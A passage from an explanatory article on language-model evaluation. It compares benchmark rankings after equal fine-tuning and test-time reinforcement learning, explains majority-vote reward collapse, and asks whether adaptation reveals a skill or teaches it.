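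The researchers tested every model zero-shot, first as released and then after low-rank fine-tuning on the benchmark's training questions, for five epochs at the best of three learning rates. They tried the instruction-tuned models with and without a chat template and kept whichever worked better. In the rare cases where fine-tuning didn't help, mostly with models under 500 million parameters, they used the original score.

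### Counting the pairs that two benchmarks order differently

To measure agreement between two rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Four models make six pairs. Both benchmarks put A above B, A above C, A above D, B above D and C above D, but they disagree about B and C. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reversed order, divided by the total:

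$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings have a value near 0. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently is $(1 - \tau)/2$.

The average tau between two benchmarks rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after. The 61 models form 1,830 pairs, so two typical benchmarks disagreed on the order of roughly 440 pairs before fine-tuning and 220 after. By the rule of thumb in *Benchmark^2* (2026), which proposes ways to judge benchmarks, agreement above 0.7 is high and agreement from 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate.

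Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Both exceptions involve Social-IQA, a test of common sense about social situations. Social-IQA's agreement with CommonsenseQA, which is supposed to test something similar, fell from 0.72 to 0.59. NQ-Open changed the most, with its average agreement with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74.

Benchmarks of the same kind also disagreed before fine-tuning. Average agreement among the language-understanding benchmarks rose from 0.54 to 0.75 after fine-tuning. For mathematics it rose from 0.55 to 0.84, though this is based on a single comparison, between GSM8K and MathQA.

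Random error explains little of this increase in agreement. Fine-tuning still raised agreement from 0.58 to 0.77 when two models counted as tied unless their scores differed significantly, and from 0.51 to 0.80 when only benchmarks with more than 2,000 test questions were included. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, without any fine-tuning, raised agreement only from 0.52 to 0.61. Wang and Heckel report an improvement similar to that from fine-tuning on two mathematics benchmarks, using reinforcement learning instead of SFT.

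Raw scores can still be informative when rankings disagree. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used a model's scores on five benchmarks, without equal fine-tuning, to predict its scores on the rest, with a median error of about 4 points. The method can learn that a certain pattern of scores usually goes with a weak result on another benchmark, whereas tau only compares two rankings at a time. But it needs scores from several benchmarks, which someone with a single leaderboard doesn't have.

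### The link with perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Since models split text into tokens differently, Zhang and colleagues used a closely related measure, bits per byte, which divides by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

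Base models are trained to predict text, but the ones that did this best, as measured by perplexity, often didn't do best on benchmarks, so researchers had largely stopped using perplexity to compare models. Zhang and colleagues checked this by measuring how well models predicted Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and abstracts of scientific papers, all from 2025 so that none of the models could have trained on them. They left out the Gemma models because the testing software mishandled long texts for them, giving one Gemma model 18.7 bits per byte on Wikipedia, compared with about 1.1 for a small Pythia model.

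Before fine-tuning, the average tau between a perplexity ranking and a benchmark ranking was 0.48. It rose to 0.74 after the researchers fine-tuned the models on each benchmark's training questions and, for perplexity, on training text from the same three sources.

They then compared perplexity before any fine-tuning with benchmark rankings after it. For base models, the average tau was 0.78. The correlation was strongest between Wikipedia perplexity and PIQA, a test of physical common sense (0.93), and weaker between Wikipedia perplexity and GSM8K (0.66). For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a high perplexity may only reflect that tuning.

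The researchers take the result for base models as evidence that fine-tuning didn't create the agreement. Because they used the same training method on all 24 benchmarks, a model that responded badly to low-rank training, or to those three learning rates, could have ranked low on every benchmark. The rankings would then have agreed for a reason unrelated to the model's quality. But fine-tuning couldn't have affected a perplexity measured beforehand. If that perplexity predicts the later ranking, the ranking must largely reflect something that was already true of the models.

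This is a good argument against a pure artefact, but it doesn't identify what causes the link. Larger models predict text better and also tend to score higher after fine-tuning, so size alone could produce much of it.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, held model size fixed. They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining with different objectives, data mixtures and filters, then fine-tuned each variant on three kinds of task. Perplexity correctly predicted the better of two fine-tuned variants only 33% to 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Five-shot scores on questions with supporting documents were correct 70% to 77% of the time.

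Perplexity probably failed in large part because the variants had different training objectives. Some were trained to fill in missing stretches of text, which can help with later fine-tuning but isn't what ordinary perplexity measures. A version of perplexity based on filling in gaps was right 61% to 70% of the time. The base models in Zhang and colleagues' study all learned mainly by predicting the next token, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a small difference in perplexity between two models of the same size is a weak reason to choose one.

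### One factor behind most of the scores

Zhang and colleagues also put all the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and asked how simple a description could reproduce it. Principal component analysis answers this by finding the single number per model that accounts for as much of the variation as possible. In symbols, it approximates the score of model $j$ on benchmark $i$ as

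$$s_{ij} \approx m_i + b_i g_j,$$

where $m_i$ is the benchmark's average score, $g_j$ is the model's number, and $b_i$ is how strongly scores on that benchmark depend on it. If the approximation were perfect, knowing $g_j$ would be enough to fill in the model's whole row.

Before fine-tuning, this first component accounted for 70% of the variance and the second for 13%. After fine-tuning, the first accounted for 86% and the second for 7%. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%. The researchers suggest that the other components partly reflected how much practice each model had had with particular tasks, which would explain why they shrank.

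A single component could account for most of the variation in language models' scores even if the models had no single general ability. If we measured the height, shoe size and vocabulary of children aged 4 to 14, one number would account for most of the variation, because older children are taller, have bigger feet and know more words. Shoe size and vocabulary would still be different traits. For language models, the counterpart of age may be pretraining compute, which correlates strongly with the first component. Zhang says it is still unclear what the factor is, and mentions data quality, architecture and training choices as other possible contributors.

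### How much of the agreement comes from size

When models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, benchmarks can rank them similarly overall without helping anyone choose between models of similar size. Suppose three-quarters of the pairs differ so much in size that the larger model scores higher on every benchmark, and each benchmark orders the remaining quarter at random. Two benchmarks would then disagree on about half of those remaining pairs, or 12.5% of all pairs, which makes tau 0.75. This is almost exactly the agreement the study found.

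The real results are better than that, but not by as much as one would hope. The researchers grouped the models by size, with at least five in each group, and recalculated the average agreement between benchmarks:

| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
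| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Each range leaves out its upper limit. With a tau of 0.28, two benchmarks rank about 36% of model pairs in opposite orders, compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. Most people choosing a model have a fixed budget for running it, so they compare models within one row of this table, and the 0.76 in the last row doesn't apply to them.

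The model families show the same pattern. The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, and the largest took about 170 times as much compute as the smallest. Agreement among them rose from 0.25 to 0.88. The Yi models differ in compute by less than a factor of two, and agreement among them rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

Zhang and colleagues reply that agreement should be lower within a size group, because size is the main thing that distinguishes the models. That is true, and differences in size can't explain why agreement improved after fine-tuning, since the same 61 models were compared before and after. Fine-tuning also raised agreement in every size group. Most plausibly, unequal preparation had partly hidden the advantage of models with more pretraining, and equal fine-tuning made it visible. There is much less evidence that equal fine-tuning reveals a stable order among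 models with similar pretraining.

### Agreement is not validity

Benchmarks could agree because they share a flaw, just as bathroom scales that all read two kilograms too heavy would agree. They could also agree because they all measure something other than what their names suggest.

Social scientists therefore check that tests of the same concept agree (convergent validity) and that they agree less with tests of other concepts (discriminant validity). In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these checks to 53 instruction-tuned models and 56 capability and safety benchmarks, without fine-tuning the models. Rankings on benchmarks of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks of the same capability.

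Scoring format also mattered. Desai and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a label, and free answers graded by another language model. They found that sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks' rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. They also found that, when scored by accuracy, BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning.

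Equal fine-tuning does not obviously help the benchmarks distinguish between skills. After it, Zhang and colleagues' language-understanding benchmarks agreed about as closely with the question-answering benchmarks (0.76) as with each other (0.75). These skills may improve together as models get more pretraining, or most of the benchmarks may now measure how well a model learns to pick the right option from a few thousand or more examples. The second explanation can't fully account for the agreement, because NQ-Open and GSM8K, which require written answers, also came to agree with the rest. But these two benchmarks are weak evidence about long reasoning, programming or work with tools, none of which the study tested.

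The choice of benchmarks may also have affected the result. Of 37 candidates with enough training data, the researchers dropped seven that require written answers, because these took too long to run or were too hard for small models. They dropped another six for anomalies. On five of these, many very small models didn't improve, and keeping them would probably have lowered agreement after fine-tuning. The sixth, Paws-EN, originally ranked models in an order that ran against nearly all the other rankings, which the researchers attribute to an odd prompt. Dropping it raised agreement before fine-tuning, so this exclusion probably worked against their conclusion.

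### Whether a user needs benchmarks to agree

Some researchers think disagreement between benchmarks is useful, because models have different strengths and users can pick the benchmark closest to their own work. Zhang and colleagues reply that benchmarks meant to test the same skill also ranked models differently, so users wouldn't know which to trust. They add that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that many users will adapt the model anyway. The first two points are persuasive for anyone relying on published scores, but less so for users who can build a small test from their own work, because that test can match the application much more closely than a public benchmark.

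Zhang and colleagues don't want equal fine-tuning to replace direct evaluation for measuring how models perform as released. In an earlier version of the paper, they recommended making it a default component of benchmarking, but in the published version they call it, slightly more cautiously, a complement to existing practice. They acknowledge that it takes extra compute but argue that evaluators could offset this by running fewer benchmarks, since a ranking on one benchmark would carry over to others. Judging by their figures, this would work for comparing models of very different sizes, but evaluators comparing similar models would still need several benchmarks.

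### Choosing a model to fine-tune

The researchers have turned the method into a public leaderboard, LM-Harmony, which ranks models by their scores after equal fine-tuning on each benchmark. It is meant for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data. The researchers say its rankings are much more likely to carry over to such work than an ordinary leaderboard's. This claim is reasonable for models of different sizes but doubtful for models of about the same size. The models in the study are now old, but users can test newer ones from Hugging Face with the code, socialfoundations' *LM-Harmony*, on any supported benchmark that has training data.

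*No Second Run* (2026) also suggests that initial scores are a poor guide to which base model is the best starting point. It fine-tunes different base models on the same data from one field and finds that a model with a lower initial score can overtake one with a higher score after enough training.

Finding such models may not require full fine-tuning. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) looks for tests of a base model that take little compute and predict how good a coding agent it will become. The best one gives the model the beginning of a software task and lets it try 32 times to continue. Across ten models, the ranking from this test had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking after further training, as measured by Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. A test of how well the model predicted the decisive actions in a task, which is similar to measuring perplexity on task-specific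 text, reached 0.83. But the ten include both Gemma 4 26B and the far larger Kimi K2, so differences in size may again have made the ranking easier to predict.

A sensible first step is to decide how large a model one can run, since size and pretraining compute explain much of the ranking after fine-tuning. Perplexity on recent text can then help rule out clearly weaker base models, though not instruction-tuned ones. Few-shot scores on related tasks are a better guide when the candidates are close in size. Zeng and colleagues found that even these predictions were near chance when two models scored almost equally after fine-tuning, but about 90% accurate when their scores were far apart. The last step is to fine-tune the two or three remaining candidates on a sample of one's own data and compare them on questions left out of training.

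## Reinforcement learning before the test

Equal fine-tuning requires training data that match the test, and many benchmarks don't include any. For a specialised subject such as medical diagnosis, an evaluator would have to pay doctors to write the examples. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs far less prepared data, because the model makes its own training material by answering questions, and the evaluator only has to decide which answers to reward. In March 2026, Wang and Heckel introduced a method based on this idea, test-time RL alignment (TTRA), which prepares a model with one labelled example and the unlabelled test questions.

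### Rewarding a model's own answers

After SFT, a model's score depends partly on whose answers it learned to imitate, and good answers can teach it facts or methods it didn't have. RL can only reward answers that the model gives, so a short run mostly changes how often the model gives answers it could already produce. This makes RL attractive for elicitation.

RLVR normally needs correct answers to check against. An evaluator has them for the test questions, because scoring requires them, but training on them would be contamination. TTRA therefore uses a correct answer only for its single labelled example. On the test questions, it rewards whichever answer the model gives most often.

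### The group-relative update

Both stages of TTRA use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model answers one question many times, and each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, here 1 or 0. The advantage of an answer is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

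Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference model. An older method, PPO, needed a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

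Suppose 18 of 32 answers earn the reward. The mean is 18/32, or 0.5625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5625 \times 0.4375}$, or about 0.496. Each of the 18 answers gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.5625)/0.496$, or about +0.88, and each of the other 14 gets about −1.13. In general, if a share $p$ of the answers earn the reward, the two advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$:

| Rewarded answers, of 32 | Advantage of a rewarded answer | Advantage of any other answer |
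|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| 18 | +0.88 | −1.13 |
| 28 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 31 | +0.18 | −5.57 |

If all 32 answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If 31 earn the same reward, the one exception gets a very large positive or negative advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to the division by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. This is more worrying with majority voting than with correct labels, because a single answer that differs from the other 31 gets an advantage of −5.57 even if it is the only right one.

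### Stage one: a single labelled example

Wang and Heckel use reinforcement learning to train a model on one randomly chosen question and its correct answer. When they prepared models for GSM8K, the model answered the question 32 times at each of 100 steps and was rewarded for each answer that matched the correct one. Training on one question can teach the model to work through a problem, finish, and put the answer where the scoring program reads it, but it can't teach much mathematics.

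In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve a model's performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

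The training problem doesn't have to be hard. One problem that worked nearly as well asks for the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The model could usually do everything except the last step, a cube root, and the label was slightly off (12.8, when the root is closer to 12.7). Training seems to help more when the model sometimes gives the labelled answer. It almost never did so for two other problems, because one had a wrong label and the other was too difficult. Training on these raised MATH500 by only 18 and 9 points, compared with at least 28 for the other problems the researchers list. An evaluator should therefore choose an easy example, as Wang and Heckel did for MATH500.

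Much of the gain came from learning the answer format. Before training, only 60% of the model's outputs on MATH500 had an answer in the required box. When Wang and colleagues rewarded every output with a readable final answer, right or wrong, accuracy reached 65.4%. Training on the same sail problem with a reward only for correct answers brought it to 72.8%. Rewarding readable answers regardless of correctness therefore produced about four-fifths of the improvement, which is what we'd expect if the original score was low mostly because the model was unfamiliar with the task.

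An evaluator could also put the example in the prompt. With the sail problem as a worked example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 59.0% without training. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 75.4%, only slightly below the 79.2% it reached through RL on this benchmark.

These figures are probably a bit high, because the researchers chose which checkpoints to report by their scores on the same benchmarks. One example is not always enough. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3.2% to 43.6% with one problem, but to 57.2% with 1,209. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 5 points from one problem, though it gained even less from the full set. The model also overfits if it trains for long enough. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, its written reasoning for that problem turned into multilingual gibberish, although its answers to test questions stayed normal.

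### Stage two: voting on the test questions

The second stage uses the test questions without their answers. The model answers a question 32 times, a program extracts the final answers, and the most common one is treated as correct. If 18 of the 32 answers are 42, those 18 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, whether or not 42 is right. The update then works as before. Wang and Heckel run 300 steps with four questions each, and at every step the most recently updated model generates the answers used for the vote. Afterwards they sample 32 new answers to each question, score them against the correct answers, and report the average accuracy.

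This stage is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *TTRL* as a way to improve models without labelled data. They take 64 samples for the vote and train on 32 of them. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where it did almost as well as RL that used the correct answers to the test questions.

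A model trained on its own majority votes can become more accurate than its original votes. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B this way on AMC, another mathematics competition, its average accuracy ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority votes. They attribute this to the votes improving along with the model.

A second reason is that a wrong majority still produces many correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those that correct labels would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most didn't match the majority answer either, so they correctly received no reward. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

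The 92% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose 4 of 32 sampled answers to a question are right, 6 give the same wrong answer, and the other 22 are scattered. The 22 scattered answers are rewarded correctly, but the 6 matching wrong answers get an advantage of +2.08 each and the 4 right ones get −0.48, so training favours the wrong answer on that question. The model can still improve overall if it learns habits from other questions that carry over, such as finishing its working and boxing the result.

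Lucky hits should also be rarer in multiple-choice tests, where wrong answers are spread over only a few letters. This may partly explain why TTRL didn't help Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GPQA, which has four options per question. The model's score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. It may also have known too little science. Zuo and colleagues found that prior knowledge matters a good deal. TTRL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 45 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and by 17 points on the hardest.

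### What TTRA does to rankings

Wang and Heckel first checked whether TTRA makes model rankings agree across benchmarks, as equal fine-tuning does. They ranked models from the Qwen, Hunyuan, Yi, Gemma and Llama families on GSM8K and MathQA. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.58 under direct evaluation to 0.91 after TTRA.

This figure, $\rho$, is presumably Spearman's rank correlation, which is usually higher than the Kendall's tau that Zhang and colleagues used. In the earlier example of four models, Spearman's correlation would be 0.8 and tau would be 0.67. The improvement is therefore roughly consistent with the rise in tau from 0.55 to 0.84 that Zhang and colleagues found for the same two benchmarks, and it doesn't show that RL works better than SFT.

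A third benchmark, GSM-plus-mini, consists of altered GSM8K questions and, like GSM8K, requires numerical answers. Model rankings on these two benchmarks agreed both before and after TTRA. MathQA is multiple-choice, so the rankings disagreed only where the formats differed, which fits the task-familiarity explanation well. However, three mathematics benchmarks are limited evidence, and differences in model size could explain some of the agreement, as they did with equal fine-tuning.

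### Diagnosing abdominal pain

The clinical test is a better example of when an evaluator would need TTRA, because it has no training set. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, MIMIC-CDM, which uses the hospital records of 2,400 patients who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). In the simpler version, the model reads the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and scan reports, then names the disease.

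Hager and colleagues tested Llama 2 and four models derived from it, all much weaker than today's models, and found them 16 to 25 points less accurate than doctors. Part of this gap seems to have come from the form of the task. Llama 2 Chat failed to follow the instructions for giving a diagnosis with almost every patient, and asking for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" raised its accuracy on pancreatitis by 8.7 points.

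Wang and Heckel applied TTRA to newer models, using four labelled cases, one for each disease, instead of a single example. Gemma-3-1B rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing among four diseases, to 42.3%. MedGemma-4B, a model adapted for medicine, rose from 69.4% to 86%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B ended up close to the doctors' accuracy. Four labelled cases could hardly have taught the models to tell these diseases apart, so direct evaluation had probably understated the models' ability considerably.

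The comparison with doctors is rougher because it rests on four doctors and a sample of 80 patients. The German doctors, who were still in residency, averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. With 80 patients, a score of about 90% has a standard error of more than 3 points. Wang and Heckel also gave the models a set of diagnostic criteria in the prompt and had GPT-5 nano shorten long reports for them. The models therefore came near the doctors on four diseases, with the evidence already gathered and some help in reading it.

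### How a vote locks in a mistake

Wang and Heckel also tested each stage alone. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with either stage, more with voting than with the labelled example, and most with both. On the clinical cases, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B improved with the labelled examples alone, but with voting alone it answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25.0%.

The score is exactly 25% because Wang and Heckel calculate accuracy for each disease and then average the four. A model that always answers "appendicitis" gets 100% on one disease and 0% on the other three. Its accuracy across all patients would have been about 40%, since 957 of the 2,400 had appendicitis, and the collapse would have been easier to miss.

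A model that can barely handle the task may lean slightly towards "appendicitis" whatever the case. That answer then wins many of the votes, and each win makes it more likely on all the other cases too, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Once the model gives it every time, all the answers match the majority, so all the advantages are zero. The majority-vote reward does nothing to counter this drift, but a labelled pancreatitis case does, because "appendicitis" receives no reward there.

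Sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of error for questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ now be the probability that a single attempt is right. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the majority of 33 attempts is wrong about 12% of the time, and the majority of 129 attempts about 1%. The probability that the vote misses the model's true favourite is at most

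$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

for $m$ attempts, so it shrinks quickly. But if $\rho$ is 0.4, the true favourite is wrong. The majority is then wrong about 88% of the time with 33 attempts and 99% with 129. Nobody can detect this from the votes alone, because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one. With more than two possible answers, the right one needs only the most votes, not more than half. Even so, *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that on complex problems the most common answer may come from a systematic bias.

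A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse on many questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual questions while three small models trained with TTRL. Overall, the models learned to solve 0.7% of the questions from scratch and got worse on 21.6%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the figures were 0.2% and 53.8%, yet its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because it became more consistent on questions it could already solve. On questions it ended up failing, the correct answer had initially won the vote more than half the time.

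The 0.7% is no drawback for elicitation, since the evaluator isn't trying to teach the model anything. The losses matter more, because they hide skills the model had. They also fall mainly on weaker models, and the stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8% of the MATH-500 questions. Majority voting could therefore exaggerate a strong model's lead over a weak one, which is the kind of bias that adaptation should remove. Lin and colleagues studied voting without a labelled first stage. TTRA has one, so it may do less harm, but nobody seems to have repeated their question-by-question count for TTRA.

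He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, are more optimistic about test-time training. They consider it safe because their models avoided collapse on small sets of questions, even when all the initial majority answers were wrong. In general, though, they find that every reward a model derives from its own outputs amplifies the preferences it started with, and that performance first rises and then falls. The clinical collapse suggests that the safety of test-time training depends on the model and the task. Lin and colleagues also found that a model can avoid total collapse and still stop answering many individual questions correctly.

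A rising reward doesn't show that the model is becoming more accurate, because it measures agreement. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), long training on majority votes made the reward jump while accuracy on separate test questions collapsed. An evaluator can get a better warning without labels by tracking how often each final answer appears across the whole test, and stop training if one starts to dominate. Lin and colleagues recommend tracking how many majority answers change from one step to the next. This number rises while right and wrong answers compete, then drops before accuracy does.

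Researchers have proposed several fixes. Lin and colleagues reduce the reward while a question's majority answer keeps changing, and keep a small reward for common minority answers. These changes raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over four benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an external tool to check answers, so that a wrong answer isn't rewarded just because it is the most common. For MathQA, Wang and Heckel take the simpler precaution of rotating the labelled example's options, so that a model can't earn the reward by always choosing the same letter.

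### Cost and limits

Wang and Heckel timed the three approaches with one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on GSM8K:

| | Direct evaluation | TTRA | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | 15 minutes for stage one, 92 for stage two | 10 hours |
| Testing | 19 minutes | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Total, relative to direct evaluation | 1 | 6.6 | 32 |

The comparison somewhat overstates how much time TTRA saves. The SFT run used the two large collections of mathematics problems from the 56-model study, and a smaller set would have taken less time. An evaluator can also reuse a model fine-tuned on mathematics for other mathematics benchmarks, whereas TTRA has to train on each benchmark's own questions. If every benchmark were about as large as GSM8K and took 107 minutes of preparation, TTRA's total time would exceed that of a single 10-hour SFT run at the sixth benchmark. TTRA clearly takes less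 time when there are only one or two benchmarks, or when no suitable training data exists.

Majority voting also works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Comparing numbers, option letters and names of diseases is easy. Comparing code is much harder, because two correct programs can look different, and programs that give the same outputs may share a bug. Wang and Heckel say that their method isn't suited to code generation for this reason. Essays and open-ended advice are also hard to compare.

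They haven't tried TTRA on agents or conversations either. MIMIC-CDM has a second version in which the model starts with only the patient's history and must request examinations, tests and scans. In Hager and colleagues' experiments, this lowered the accuracy of three models by 11 to 13 points. A model that diagnoses well after TTRA when given all the information could still be poor at deciding what to request, and practice at naming the disease wouldn't obviously help with that.

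### Choosing between SFT and RL

SFT is the better choice when a benchmark has a large, well-matched training set, or when one training set can serve several benchmarks. It also works for long or open-ended answers if the evaluator has good examples. It is safer for models so weak on the task that their majority answers are mostly wrong.

RL makes more sense when suitable examples are scarce or when imitating someone else's solutions would change how a model reasons. If the evaluator can spare a few hundred labelled questions, rewarding correct answers to those and testing on the rest avoids the risk of rewarding a majority answer that is wrong. For code, the evaluator can use practice problems with automatic tests instead. TTRA is for cases where neither is available, the answers are short, and every model in the comparison already has some competence at the task. It trains on the test questions,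 though Wang and Heckel found nearly the same accuracy on questions they had left out of training. If one model collapses under TTRA and its rivals don't, its score afterwards is weak evidence of its ability, and the evaluator should compare all the models by another method.

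## Telling whether adaptation revealed a skill or taught it

The main objection to adapting models before a test is that the training may teach the skill that the test is meant to detect. If a model scores 20% on a mathematics benchmark, trains on mathematics problems and then scores 50%, it may have been able to do the mathematics all along, or it may have learned some of it from the training, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

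### Six hundred thousand mathematics problems

The objection is strongest for the GSM8K comparison in the 56-model study. Before the test, every model trained on about 600,000 mathematics examples, roughly 80 times the size of GSM8K's own training set. Stronger models had written many of the solutions. Each solution shows how to break a problem into steps and which operation to use, as well as how to format the answer. A weak model could plausibly learn some mathematics by imitating 600,000 of them.

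The objection is weaker for MMLU, where the practice questions were mostly reading comprehension. Models also needed far fewer practice examples for MMLU than for GSM8K to get a similar drop in the compute required to beat chance. We would expect this if the MMLU practice mainly taught format and the GSM8K practice also taught some mathematics.

One reply is that a comparison is fair as long as every model gets the same preparation, whether that preparation teaches format or mathematics. Equal preparation is enough for comparing models' potential, whether to choose a base model to fine-tune or to test if newer models beat older ones trained with the same compute.

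But equal preparation doesn't show what the models could do beforehand. Suppose that, once they understand the format, model A can already solve 50% of the problems and model B can solve 20%, and that both reach 55% after the same training. The tie correctly compares their potential, but it hides a 30-point difference in what they knew. Equal preparation also can't show whether a new training method gave a model an ability it lacked, or how easily someone could bring out a dangerous skill in a released model. To answer these questions, the evaluator has to work out how much of the gain came from teaching. Most available tests rely on the idea that bringing out an existing skill should take much less training than teaching a new one.

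### How few examples suffice

The simplest test is to count the training examples. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) applied it to small models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on ordinary sentences but much worse on "challenge" sets of altered ones. One set added "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, which makes no logical difference. The researchers fine-tuned the models on a few altered examples, then retested them on both ordinary and altered sentences.

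If a model recovers on the altered sentences after adaptation and still does well on ordinary ones, it had probably just never seen sentences like the altered ones. If neither score changes, the weakness is in the model. If the ordinary score falls, the altered set probably conflicts with the ordinary one, and the result is harder to interpret.

Fine-tuning on only 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap for one of the models on the "true is true" set, and its ordinary score stayed high. But fine-tuning barely helped with misspelled words, even in a version of the model that read words letter by letter.

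On the numerical reasoning set, the same model closed the whole gap after 100 examples, but its ordinary score dropped substantially. Liu and colleagues then found that three simple rules could score over 80% on this set. For example, 35% of the second sentences contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those had the same correct label. The model probably learned shortcuts like these, so the fine-tuning neither revealed an existing ability to reason about numbers nor taught it.

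A quick gain is good evidence that adaptation didn't teach the model much, but the model may still have learned a shortcut. The evaluator can check for this by retesting the model on a different benchmark of the same skill, where the shortcut shouldn't work.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, show how hidden skills and shortcuts can arise in very small models with simple abilities, such as counting how often a letter appears in a string. Fine-tuning usually left the original ability in place and added a thin "wrapper" that changed its output. When an ability seemed to have disappeared, a few more training steps could bring it back. This supports the idea that fast recovery indicates an existing skill, at least in models this simple.

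But a wrapper can also be a shortcut. Suppose a model already counts one letter, and researchers fine-tune it to count a second letter in strings where the second always appears three more times than the first. The model can get every training example right by counting the first letter and adding three. If it learns to do that, it will fail on strings where the difference isn't three.

Slow gains are harder to interpret. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that training after pretraining mostly brings out what a model already has. It acknowledges a counterexample, OpenMathInstruct 2, where performance kept improving with up to 14.3 million training examples, but responds that most of the gain comes early. That seems right, though the later gains could still come from teaching. If a curve rises steeply over the first hundred examples and then climbs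 slowly for another half a million, the training could easily have both brought out existing skill and taught new skill.

### Training on arbitrary labels

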